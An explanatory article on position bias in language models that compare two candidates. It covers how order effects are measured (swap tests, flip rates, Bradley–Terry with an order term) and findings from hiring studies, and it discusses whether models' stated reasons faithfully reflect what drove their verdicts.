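# Order Effects When Language Models Compare Two Candidates, and the Reasons They Give

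## Comparing two candidates with a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue whatever text a person gives it, called the prompt. Since the continuation can be a judgement, people also use language models to choose between candidates. They put two candidates into one prompt, such as two job applicants or two answers to the same question, and ask which is better. Researchers call this pairwise comparison. They study it closely because the model's choice can depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt, while the reasons it gives are about the candidates themselves. This dependence is called an order effect or position bias.

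### The task

A prompt for pairwise comparison contains an instruction, then a job description or a question, then the two candidates, one of which has to come first. A candidate's position, first or second, is its slot. The model replies with a verdict, which is its choice between the candidates, and usually with stated reasons, which are its justification for the verdict.

Prompt wording varies considerably between studies. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tell the model to act as a hiring manager, show it two CVs under the headings "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", and ask only for the name of the stronger candidate. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, adds a job description and lets the model answer at length, then uses a second, smaller model to extract the chosen applicant's name from the answer.

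In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) give a widely used template for comparing two answers written by other models. They instruct the model doing the comparison, called a language-model judge, to weigh the answers' helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The judge must first give a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie in a fixed format. They also tell it not to let the order of the answers influence its decision.

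The template of Zheng and colleagues asks the model to explain before it gives a verdict, so the explanation is already in the text and could influence the verdict. A model that names the winner first is explaining a choice it has already stated. A prompt like that of Yin and colleagues yields a verdict without reasons.

### Where people use it

Rozado points to several companies that already use language models to analyse CVs, some of which advertise the results as free of bias. He doesn't say how many of these products put two applicants into the same prompt, and a tool can also rate each CV separately. But he notes that employers usually narrow the field to a few finalists with similar qualifications, and someone then has to compare them and choose.

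The use that researchers know best is grading the output of other models. Developers want to know whether a new chatbot answers better than an old one, and open questions have no answer key. People can read both answers and vote, but Zheng and colleagues describe human evaluation as slow and costly, and they propose a strong language model as a substitute. The practice is now routine in research. For example, *MindTailor* (2026) presents a system that writes personalised emotional support, and its main results rely heavily on language-model judges that compare answers in pairs.

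The same verdicts can also become training material. Developers collect preference data, in which each record contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and then train a model to produce answers more like the chosen ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) lists several public datasets in this form, some based on human choices and some on a model's. The records keep which answer won but not which slot it was in, so they don't show whether the slot influenced the choice.

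### Why compare when one could score

A language model can also score candidates one at a time. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) calls this direct scoring, in contrast to pairwise comparison. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses both methods. In its direct scoring, the model returns only a whole number from 0 to 100. In its comparisons, the model sees two answers to the same question and returns A, B or a tie, with a rating of its own confidence.

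A large advantage of direct scoring is that it avoids order effects between candidates, because each prompt contains only one. Pairwise comparison may introduce such effects, so there must be other reasons to choose it.

One reason to compare candidates directly is that marks are coarse. Two good applicants may both get an 8, which doesn't help an employer with one job to offer. Zheng and colleagues argue that a judge grading single answers may miss subtle differences between a particular pair, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when one judge model replaces another. Yin and colleagues describe a growing line of work in which researchers recommend relative judgements as more consistent and closer to how people judge. Rozado wants to find biases, and expects them to surface more readily when a model has to choose between two people than when it rates each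 alone.

Sometimes the purpose determines whether to compare candidates or score each one separately. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise ranking as central to collecting preferences and to alignment (training models to behave as people want), and single scores as better where a judgement has to stand on its own. For example, a teacher marking a student's proof needs to know how much credit it deserves, and learning that it is better than another student's proof does not help much.

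Comparing candidates in pairs also has drawbacks unrelated to the order in which they appear. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten applicants make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, whereas scoring a hundred applicants directly would take a hundred prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also cautions that a judge required to pick a winner will pick one even when its separate scores for the two answers barely differ, so a win does not necessarily reflect a real difference in quality. Allowing ties reduces this problem if the model uses them.

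### Sampling and temperature

A model may give different verdicts on the same pair even when the order stays the same. This is because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives sampling as the ordinary reason why the same question can get different answers from the same chatbot.

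Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Anthropic's *Method*, a page of documentation for programmers who use the company's Claude models, describes it as the amount of randomness in the response, on a scale from 0 to 1 with 1 as the default. (Some other companies allow higher values.) If pᵢ is the probability of token i at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

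pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. Low temperatures exaggerate whatever lead the likeliest token has. Suppose that a model is about to name one of two applicants, with a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. At temperature 1 it names the favourite in about six runs out of ten. At 0.5 the probability of the favourite rises to 0.69, and at 0.25 to 0.84. The formula breaks down at exactly 0, so there the software simply takes the likeliest token every time.

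Testing a model only at temperature 0 loses information, because a lead of 60 to 40 and a lead of 99 to 1 produce the same verdict every time. Yin and colleagues therefore query their models at temperature 0 and again at higher settings. They treat each reply at temperature 1 as an independent draw and count how often each candidate wins. In this literature, saying that a model "prefers" a candidate describes such a frequency and implies nothing about whether the model has likes or dislikes.

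Sampling also complicates the swap test, the basic experiment on order, in which the experimenter shows the same two candidates again in the opposite order with nothing else changed. If the verdict changes after a single swap at temperature 1, the cause may be the order or just random sampling. Researchers deal with this by repeating each order many times or by testing many pairs. Rozado also keeps the temperature the same for both presentations of a pair. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness but not all, since both Anthropic and Thinking Machines warn that replies can still vary.

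Fewer models now let users set the randomness of their answers. Rozado found that some reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, do not accept the parameter that controls it. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the parameter too, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. With such a model, an experimenter has to accept the randomness the company has set and can measure it only by repeating trials.

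### One pair in two orders

Suppose two people apply for a job whose description mentions both experience and a certificate, without ranking one above the other. Applicant R has eight years' experience and no certificate, while Applicant S has four years' experience and the certificate. A sensible employer could hire either.

Suppose the employer shows candidate R and then candidate S to a language model, and the model picks R for "depth of experience". The employer then opens a fresh session and shows S before R, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and the model picks S for "certified expertise". The employer repeats both prompts several times and keeps getting the same two results, so sampling is not the explanation.

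Each reply reads well and cites a merit, meaning a strength of the chosen applicant offered as grounds for the verdict. R does have more experience, and S does hold the certificate, so a manager who saw only one of the replies would have no reason to question it. But the two prompts describe the same applicants and the same job, and differ only in the order of the applicants. R has exactly the same experience when listed second and loses, so it is hard to know what "depth of experience" explains.

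When a model explains why it recommended a loan or a diagnosis, nobody can easily list the true causes and check the explanation against them. A swap test is useful because the experimenter knows one cause, the order of the candidates, which the experimenter sets and which has nothing to do with merit.

### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have one quality without the other, and they consider high plausibility with low faithfulness especially dangerous. They give the example of a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and assumes it describes how the program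 actually reached its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote about language technology in general, before chatbots that explain themselves were in wide use. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the same distinction to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. They argue that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers towards explanations that sound good, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Zheng and colleagues had listed explanations among the main attractions of a language-model judge, saying that they make its output interpretable, but explanations do this only to the extent that they are faithful.

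People disagree about what counts as a language model's "reasoning process", but a narrower definition is enough for pairwise comparison. Stated reasons are faithful if they report what produced the verdict. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) similarly defines faithfulness by the gap between the factors that an explanation implies were influential and the factors that actually were. Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees, because reasons can name one real influence and omit another. Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

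Reading the reasons closely will not reveal how faithful they are. A reader can check the reply about R against the CV and find it accurate and persuasive without learning whether R's experience affected the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which do not always agree. The swap test is an indirect test.

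Many studies have recorded how a model's verdicts change when experimenters swap the order of two candidates. Far fewer have examined the reasons the model gave in the same comparisons, so the evidence about its reasons is much weaker than the evidence about its verdicts.

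## What an order effect is and how it is measured

### The effect of a slot on a verdict

Suppose a language model compares two candidates, X and Y, many times. Let p₁ be the probability that X wins when X comes first in the prompt, and p₂ the probability that X wins when X comes second. The order effect for this pair is the difference p₁ − p₂. If X wins 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second, the order effect is 20 percentage points in favour of the first position, even though the model favours X in both orders.

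The difference is the same for both candidates. If there are no ties, Y wins whenever X loses, so Y wins 30% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, which is also a difference of 20 points. A positive difference is called primacy and a negative one recency.

An order effect is a causal quantity because it compares what happens to the same pair under two conditions. In medicine, a person either takes a drug or doesn't, so researchers can't observe both conditions for one person and instead compare groups of patients. With a language model, the experimenter can show the same pair in both orders in separate sessions, and the first session does not affect the second. The candidates' qualifications, length and style are identical in the two prompts, so they can't explain a difference between p₁ and p₂. Statisticians say this design identifies the effect, meaning that enough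 data of this kind would determine it exactly.

Showing each pair in only one order does not identify an order effect. If the first-shown candidate wins 60% of the time, the model may favour the first slot, or the better candidates may have come first more often. For this reason, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which reruns comparisons from political science, does not compare its own order effects with those of published models that saw each pair once. Randomizing the order of each pair puts strong candidates in each slot about equally often over many pairs, so an average preference for one slot is likely to come from the slot. But the experimenter still doesn't know which verdicts would have changed if the order had been reversed.

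In most templates, each candidate has a label, such as "A" or "Candidate 1". Swapping the two texts under fixed labels changes both the position and the label of each candidate, so the swap test measures the combined effect of the two. Separating the effect of position from a label effect, which is a preference for a particular label, requires prompts that vary labels and positions independently.

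### Separating order from noise

Sampling alone can often change the verdict. If candidate X wins 60% of the time in either position, the order effect is zero, but two runs will still produce different winners 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6), whether or not the experimenter swaps the candidates between runs.

The experimenter therefore needs a same-order baseline, which is the rate at which verdicts change when nothing changes in the prompt. A little algebra shows how the two rates are related:

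disagreement between runs in opposite orders = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

average disagreement between runs in the same order = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

difference = (p₁ − p₂)²

The excess over the baseline is the square of the order effect. In the example with 90% and 70%, runs in opposite orders disagree 34% of the time and runs in the same order 30% of the time, so an order effect of 20 points adds only four points of disagreement. A high rate of changed verdicts can therefore be mostly noise, and noise can make a real order effect hard to detect from that rate.

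The baseline varies greatly between models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four language-model judges ten times on identical comparisons at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts from run to run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. The noise was concentrated in a minority of close comparisons. Among the items where Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict ever changed, it flipped about 40% of the time. In a small pilot, Ayyagari also reran everything with the order reversed and found nearly the same amount of noise in each order (2.86% and 2.89% for one judge). The pilot is a weak test of close comparisons because it used answers from two models that differed widely in strength.

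The swap test is easy to interpret when a model usually gives the same answer to a repeated request. The model in *JEV versus LLMs* gave the same winner for 98.6% of 493 repeated requests, but swapping the order changed the winner for 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, so random variation explains only a small part of those changes. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions twice, either with the options in the same order both times or in different orders. For two of three commercial models, in contrast, the answer changed about as often in both cases. Someone who looked only at the reordered calls would have mistaken much of that random variation for an order effect.

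Some studies use less direct baselines. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decide legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changes the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. To rule out instability, the study compares these figures with how consistently the models decide when they see no arguments. But a dispute without arguments is a different prompt, and a model may be more or less consistent on it than on the full case.

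*The Coin Flip Judge?* asked each question 50 times at temperature 1 and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict. Because it randomised the order of the candidates from trial to trial, this figure mixes noise with any order effects the judges had.

### Three measures from *Judging the Judges*

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate measures of noise, sensitivity to order, and which position a judge favors, and applies them to 15 language-model judges comparing answers.

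Repetition stability measures noise. The experimenter asks the same question several times in the same order and records how often the model gives its most frequent verdict:

repetition stability = (1/N) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) maxₖ |Cₖʲ|

Here N is the number of questions, nⱼ is the number of times the experimenter asked question j, and |Cₖʲ| is the number of times the model chose option k in response to question j. A value of 1 means the model never changed its verdict on any question.

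Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in both orders:

position consistency = (1/n) Σⱼ 1{same winner in both orders of pair j}

The term in braces counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Shi and colleagues report a stability of 0.96 and a consistency of 0.82 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, but the two scores are on different scales. To measure stability, they asked each question three times with the candidates in the same order. If the model has only two options, a question scores 1 when all three answers agree and 2/3 when they split two to one, so an average of 0.96 means that about 12% of questions split. In a split, two of the three possible pairs of runs disagree, so two runs in the same order disagree on about 8% of questions, compared with 18% for runs in opposite orders.

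By the same conversion, o1-mini's stability of 0.90 corresponds to 20% disagreement between identical runs. Its consistency of 0.76 means that 24% of winners changed after a swap, so noise could explain much of that change. GPT-4o has the same consistency but a stability of 1.00, so almost none of its changes can be noise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. Their figures support this well for GPT-4o but much less well for o1-mini, and they measured stability on a small sample of the questions.

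Preference fairness measures which slot benefits. Let a be the number of pairs in which the first-shown candidate wins both times, and b the number in which the second-shown candidate wins both times. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of all the inconsistent pairs, then subtract:

raw score = b × b/(a + b) − a × a/(a + b)

The raw score, (b² − a²)/(a + b), simplifies to b − a. Dividing it by the number of pairs rescales it to run from −1, when the first slot wins every time, to +1, when the second slot does. Preference fairness is therefore the share of pairs that always go to the second slot minus the share that always go to the first.

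A score near zero can therefore come from a judge that rarely changes its verdict, or from one whose changes cancel out. On MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.01, although 18% of its winners changed with the order.

### How the pick rate and the flip rate fit together

Most studies report one or both of two simpler numbers. The first-shown pick rate is the share of verdicts that go to the candidate shown first. The flip rate is the share of pairs, among those with a clear winner in both orders, whose winner changes when the order is swapped. They can look unrelated, but both follow from the same three quantities:

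- S is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in both orders.
- F1 is the share in which the first-shown candidate wins both times.
- F2 is the share in which the second-shown candidate wins both times.

If there are no ties, these add up to 1. The winner changes in exactly the pairs counted by F1 and F2, so

flip rate = F1 + F2

Every pair produces two verdicts. A pair in S contributes one win for the first slot, because its winner comes first in one order and second in the other. A pair in F1 contributes two such wins and a pair in F2 none. The first-shown pick rate is therefore S/2 + F1, and replacing S with 1 − F1 − F2 gives

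first-shown pick rate = 1/2 + (F1 − F2)/2

The flip rate is the sum of the two kinds of flip, F1 and F2, while the pick rate depends on the difference between them. F1 and F2 can be calculated from both rates together, but not from either one alone.

pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, the documentation of a software package for comparing pieces of writing, shows why both are worth reporting. It contains archived results for 20 student texts, which make 190 pairs, each shown in both orders. With one of its prompts, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both chose the same winner in 83.7% of pairs, so both flipped on 31. Their first-shown pick rates were 41.8% and 57.6%. Assuming that every pair got a valid verdict in both orders, all 31 of GPT-4o's flips went to the second slot, and 30 of DeepSeek-R1's went to the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, picked the first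 text 50.5% of the time and looks nearly perfect by that measure. It flipped on 20 pairs, 11 towards the first slot and 9 towards the second.

pairwiseLLM now tests for a preference between slots by comparing the number of flips in each direction. If the slots were equally attractive, a flip in either direction would be equally likely, and 31 flips out of 31 in one direction would happen less than once in a billion tries. The true probability is higher because the same 20 texts recur across the pairs. An 11 to 9 split would be unsurprising. The package warns that such a split does not rule out bias, and that a pick rate near 50% is compatible with a preference large enough to matter.

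In April 2026 @LechMazur (2026) announced a benchmark in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. Two of its rows show how different combinations of F1 and F2 can be:

| Model | First-shown pick rate | Flip rate | F1 | F2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | 82.3% | 66.3% | about 65% | about 1% | about 34% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 56.7% | 51.7% | about 33% | about 19% | about 48% |

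For GPT-5.4, F1 − F2 is 2 × 0.823 − 1, or 64.6%, and F1 + F2 is 66.3%. Half the sum of these two figures is F1, about 65%, and half their difference is F2, about 1%. These results are approximate because the two published rates have slightly different denominators. The pick rate counts every decisive verdict, including one from a pair that tied in the other order, while the flip rate counts only pairs with a clear winner in both orders.

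When swapping the order changes GPT-5.4's verdict, the model almost always picks whichever candidate is in the first slot. Qwen3.5-122B leans toward one slot by less than seven points on average, yet its verdict changes in more than half of the pairs, so a small average lean doesn't mean that flips are rare.

But these flips may not all be order effects. A judge that ignored the stories and picked the first slot at random 56.7% of the time would choose the first slot twice in 32% of pairs and the second slot twice in 19%, for a flip rate of 51%, which is very close to the row for Qwen3.5-122B. The two rates alone can't distinguish a model that consistently prefers the first slot in some pairs and the second in others from a model that chooses nearly at random. Repeating each comparison in the same order could. The slot more clearly matters for GPT-5.4, since noise alone cannot move a pick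 rate from 50% to 82%.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, also treats the two kinds of measure as complementary. It reports a swap error, which is the share of verdicts that change when the two versions are swapped, and a statistical estimate of the lean towards the version labelled A. The swap error includes changes between a win and a tie, so it isn't directly comparable with a flip rate that leaves ties out.

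### What a flip rate says about one decision

Someone who uses a model to choose between two candidates usually sees the verdict for only one order. If the first-shown candidate won, S, F1 and F2 give the chance that the other candidate would have won in the opposite order.

A win for the first slot can arise in two ways. The pair may belong to F1, in which case the first slot wins whichever candidate occupies it. Or the pair may belong to S, with the consistent winner in the first slot by luck, which happens in half of those pairs. Only a pair in F1 would produce a different winner after a swap, so the chance is

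F1 / (F1 + S/2)

When the first-shown candidate wins, the chance that swapping the order would reverse the verdict is about 80% for GPT-5.4 (65.5/82.3) and about 57% for Qwen3.5-122B (32.6/56.7), where the denominator is the first-shown pick rate. When the second-shown candidate wins, the chance is F2/(F2 + S/2), or roughly 5% for GPT-5.4 and 44% for Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-5.4's verdicts are therefore quite dependable in this sense only when it picks the second story.

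A rate measured on a group applies to a single case only if that case is like a random draw from the group. The pair must be of the same kind as the pairs in the benchmark, the order must be unrelated to which candidate is better, and the user must know nothing else that makes a flip more or less likely. These conditions often fail. For example, two lightly edited versions of one story are much closer than most pairs of job applicants. The task matters too. In *LLMAdBench*, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight judges whose estimated lean was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both conditions, though the study may have used a different reasoning setting.

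Even within one dataset, some pairs are much more likely to flip than others. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) recorded four judges' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, as they compared each pair in one order. A simple classifier trained on these activations could predict which new pairs would flip without seeing the opposite order, and it did better than predictions that didn't use the activations. For a pair the classifier marks as unlikely to flip, the group's average flip rate would overstate the risk.

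Noise also affects what "would have won" means, because it refers to a new run in the opposite order, and a new run in the same order might also have changed the winner. The random judge in the example above would choose the other candidate 57% of the time after a swap, but also 43% of the time without one. Only the 14-point difference is due to order. For a particular decision, running that pair several times in each order is more informative than a group rate.

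### What the first slot is worth

The measures so far describe how often verdicts change. A statistical model can also express the effect of the slot in the same units as the quality of the candidates. Let q₁ and q₂ stand for the quality of the first-shown and second-shown candidates, as the judge's verdicts reveal it. Then

P(first wins) = σ(q₁ − q₂ + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Without β, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into ratings. β measures the advantage of the first slot. Being shown first changes a candidate's chance of winning as much as raising its quality by β would. If β is negative, the second slot has the advantage. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to language-model judges and traces the idea of an order term to the statisticians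 Davidson and Beaver, who published it in 1977.

The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the inverse of the logistic function, so the log-odds that X beats Y are the quality gap plus β when X comes first and the gap minus β when X comes second. Half the difference between these two log-odds is β, and half their sum is the gap. In the earlier example, X wins 90% of the time in the first slot and 70% in the second, so the log-odds are about 2.20 and 0.85. β is then about 0.67 and the quality gap about 1.52, so the advantage of being first is a little less than half of X's quality advantage over Y.

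The same β changes verdicts more often when the two candidates are closer in quality. With a β of 0.67, two equal candidates each win about 66% of the time when they come first and 34% when they come second. If one candidate is better by 4, it wins about 99% of the time in the first slot and 97% in the second. This matches Shi and colleagues' finding that their judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality.

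Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that β and the quality gap can be estimated separately from verdicts in both orders, but that verdicts in one order give only their sum. Their β counts twice in the log-odds, so their estimates for three judges, about −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35, become −0.22, −1.14 and −4.70 in the units used here. If two candidates were equally good and the judge did not declare a tie, the first-shown candidate would win about 45%, 24% and 1% of the time.

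Showing some pairs in both orders is the simplest way to estimate β, but Cai and colleagues show that it isn't always necessary. Suppose a judge sees three pairs in one order each: X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X. Adding the log-odds that the first-shown candidate wins each comparison cancels every quality term and leaves 3β. But β can't be estimated from some designs. If a developer always puts the new chatbot's answers first and the old chatbot's second, they can't tell a bonus for the first slot from better answers by the new chatbot, however many comparisons they run.

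With real data, researchers usually estimate β and all the quality scores together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. The verdicts depend on the quality scores only through their differences, so researchers fix the average score at zero. The method combines evidence from all the pairs, gives a margin of error for β, and works when some pairs appear more often in one order than the other. It can fail when the verdicts are too uniform, as when a judge always picks the first slot and the estimate of β is infinite.

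Setting β to zero in the model removes the effect of the slot, but gives a slightly different win rate from averaging over the two orders. If X wins 90% of the time in one order and 70% in the other, the average is 80%, while setting β to zero gives 82%. Cai and colleagues prove that when there is an order effect and the candidates differ in quality, the average is always closer to 50% than the win rate with β at zero, but that averaging never changes which candidate is ahead.

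This model's greatest weakness is that it gives each judge one β for every pair. If the first slot always carried the same positive bonus, the second slot could win in both orders only by chance. A large F2 that remains after subtracting the same-order noise is therefore evidence against a single β. GPT-5.4, whose F2 is about 1%, fits the assumption well on the story benchmark. In *JEV versus LLMs*, however, GPT-5.4 leaned towards the second slot in one study and had almost no average lean in another, although its flip rates were nearly equal. One β fitted to both studies would describe neither well. The paper suggests that the effect depends on the question asked and is not a fixed characteristic of the language model.

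## Order effects when the candidates are job applicants

Rozado asked 22 language models to choose between job applicants in 70 professions. The models picked the applicant shown first in 63.5% of their verdicts, an average order effect of 27 percentage points. Yin and colleagues found much larger effects in three small models, and which position those models favoured depended on the applicants' quality.

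### Rozado's hiring experiment

Thirteen of the 22 models wrote the materials, ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each profession. Rozado asked for 300 to 800 words of realistic detail, without names or other personal information. In *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, a post about the same experiment, Rozado (2025) explains that both CVs in each pair came from the ten for one profession.

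For each of the 700 job descriptions, he put a man's name on one CV and a woman's name on the other, then asked every model which applicant suited the job better. He repeated each comparison in a fresh session with the names exchanged. Of the 30,800 requests, 30,690 produced a usable verdict. In the other 110, the model refused to choose or gave a name that belonged to neither applicant.

Rozado designed the experiment to study gender, then used the same verdicts to look at order. Of the 22 models, 21 favoured the candidate listed first by a statistically significant margin. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, favoured the second. It is a reasoning model, but so are o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which all favoured the first, so reasoning before answering doesn't explain the difference.

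The same model can also favour different slots in different tasks. GPT-4o is among the 21 models that favoured the first applicant, but in pairwiseLLM's comparisons of student texts it chose the first text only 41.8% of the time.

### Whether the CVs changed places

Rozado probably didn't run a swap test. In his description of the method, the second prompt contains the same pair of CVs with the names exchanged, and he doesn't mention moving the CVs. But in a later experiment that replaces the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", he writes that he swapped the candidates' positions, "as in Experiment 1".

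Both descriptions can be right if "candidate" means the named person. Suppose Emily's CV comes first and James's second. If the two swap names, Emily is now second and James first, but the CVs haven't moved. Rozado's next study has a very similar design, and its appendix shows that the first document stays first while the gender label changes. Probably only the names moved in the hiring experiment too.

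In that case, each pair of CVs appeared in only one order, so the data can't show whether the order affected the choice in any particular pair. Rozado reports how often the first applicant won but doesn't give a flip rate.

The average is more secure because he drew the pairs at random. If every model saw the same 700 pairs and always recognised the better CV, that CV would by chance come first in 46% to 54% of the pairs in about 95 out of 100 such experiments. The 63.5% figure is far outside that range. The results for individual models are a little less certain than the significance tests suggest, because two verdicts on the same CVs in the same order give less information than two verdicts on different pairs.

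The average also sets a minimum for the flip rate. With a first-shown pick rate of 63.5%, F1 (the share of pairs that the first slot wins in both orders) exceeds F2 by 27 points, so F1 is at least 27%, and at least that many pairs would change winners after a swap. Dividing 27 by 63.5 gives about 43%, so when one of these models chose the first applicant, there was on average at least a 43% chance that a new run in the opposite order would have chosen the other one. Some of those verdicts would also have changed in a new run with the same order, because of sampling.

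### The slot and the applicant's name

Women's names won 56.9% of the same verdicts. All 22 models favoured them by a statistically significant margin, as did the pooled verdicts in every profession except carpentry, where the difference was too small to be significant. Rozado also ran related experiments with other cues, so it is possible to compare the slot with several things that should not affect a hiring decision:

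| What one applicant had | Share of verdicts won |
|---|---|
| The first slot | 63.5% |
| A woman's name and a line stating her gender | 58.9% |
| A woman's name | 56.9% |
| Pronouns after the name, when the other applicant had none | 53.0% |
| The label "Candidate A" in place of a name | 52.3% |

The last row shows a label effect. Twelve models significantly favoured "Candidate A" and two favoured "Candidate B". If each label appeared in both slots equally often, as Rozado's description implies, the slot doesn't explain this preference. The label preference is also small compared with the preference for the first slot.

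The slot and the name also combine. Exchanging the names puts the woman first in one presentation of each pair and the man first in the other, so the two overall percentages determine how often each won in each slot. Let a be the first-shown pick rate when the woman comes first and b the same rate when the man does. Then

(a + b)/2 = 0.635

(a + 1 − b)/2 = 0.569

which gives a = 0.704 and b = 0.566. A woman shown first won about 70% of the time and a man shown first about 57%. Although the models favoured women on average, a man shown first usually beat a woman shown second. In the log-odds units of the model with β, the first slot was worth about 0.57 and a woman's name about 0.30.

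In Rozado's preprint, the gender difference almost disappeared when the models rated each CV alone from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men, which also suggests that the models rated most of the CVs highly.

### Choosing someone for a promotion or a layoff

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) tested decisions about which applicant to hire, where being chosen is good for the person, and which employee to lay off, where it is bad. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, published the report in January 2026.

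Rozado tested 20 models on 24 decision scenarios. Twelve were favourable, such as who should get a promotion, a university place, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and 12 were unfavourable, such as whom to lay off, evict, arrest or deport. Ten models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, including managers' evaluations, application letters and police reports. Each model then judged 50 pairs per scenario twice, the second time with the gender labels swapped.

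In the favourable decisions, the models chose the person shown first in 57.2% of 23,983 verdicts. Many models, but not all, favoured the person shown first. The experiments on ethnicity produced similar order effects. Rozado describes the order effect as much less apparent or absent in the unfavourable decisions.

The first slot's advantage is about half as large here as in the hiring experiment and hardly larger than the advantage of being a woman, since female candidates won 56.4% of the favourable decisions. By the same calculation as before, a woman shown first would win about 64% of decisions and a man shown first about 51%, so putting a man first did little more than cancel the models' preference for women.

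The unfavourable decisions are harder to interpret. A model that tends to name whoever comes first would lay off the first employee more often, while one that rates whoever comes first more highly would lay off the second more often. These tendencies could roughly cancel out, or neither may affect such decisions. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by showing the same two employees and asking in one session whom to promote and in another whom to lay off. Rozado's scenarios use different documents for the two questions, so the subject matter changes along with the outcome.

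An average near 50% can also result from flips in both directions that cancel out, and Rozado's data can't rule this out because each document kept the same position. The data therefore don't show that a manager can safely ignore the order of two employees when asking a model which of them to lay off.

### Strong and weak applicants

Yin and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B the same résumés in both orders. The résumés were for a mechanical engineer, a registered nurse, a journalist and a real estate agent. GPT-4o-mini wrote them at four levels of quality, called Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. The researchers prompted it to give the Best résumés exceptional experience and top degrees, and the Weak ones minimal experience and few or no achievements. They then checked that the models usually preferred a résumé from a higher level to one from the level below.

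The order experiment compared two résumés from the same level. To separate the résumé from the name on it, the researchers exchanged the names as well as the order, and in the main experiment both applicants had the same gender. Each model gave 192 verdicts per level at temperature 1. The table shows how often it chose the first applicant:

| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
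|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favored the first applicant among the best résumés and the second among the weakest, though they switched at different levels. At the Weak level, all 576 verdicts went to the second applicant, so swapping the order always changed the winner (a flip rate of 100%). The results at temperature 0 followed the same pattern.

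Llama 3 8B strongly preferred the applicant listed first when the résumés were good and the one listed second when they were poor. Pooling the quality levels would hide much of this, because the model chose the first applicant in about 43% of all its verdicts, which looks like a mild preference for the second.

Yin and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a model may judge each candidate against an implicit standard learned in training, overrating candidates above the standard and penalising those below it. This would help the first of two strong candidates and hurt the first of two weak ones. The researchers concede that the idea doesn't extend easily to choices among three candidates.

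The pattern fits Rozado's results reasonably well. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the 21 models that favoured the first applicant in his. The models rated his CVs above 8.6 out of 10 on average, so his applicants may resemble the Best level more than the others. His experiment included no deliberately weak applicants, so it couldn't have revealed a switch to favouring the second applicant.

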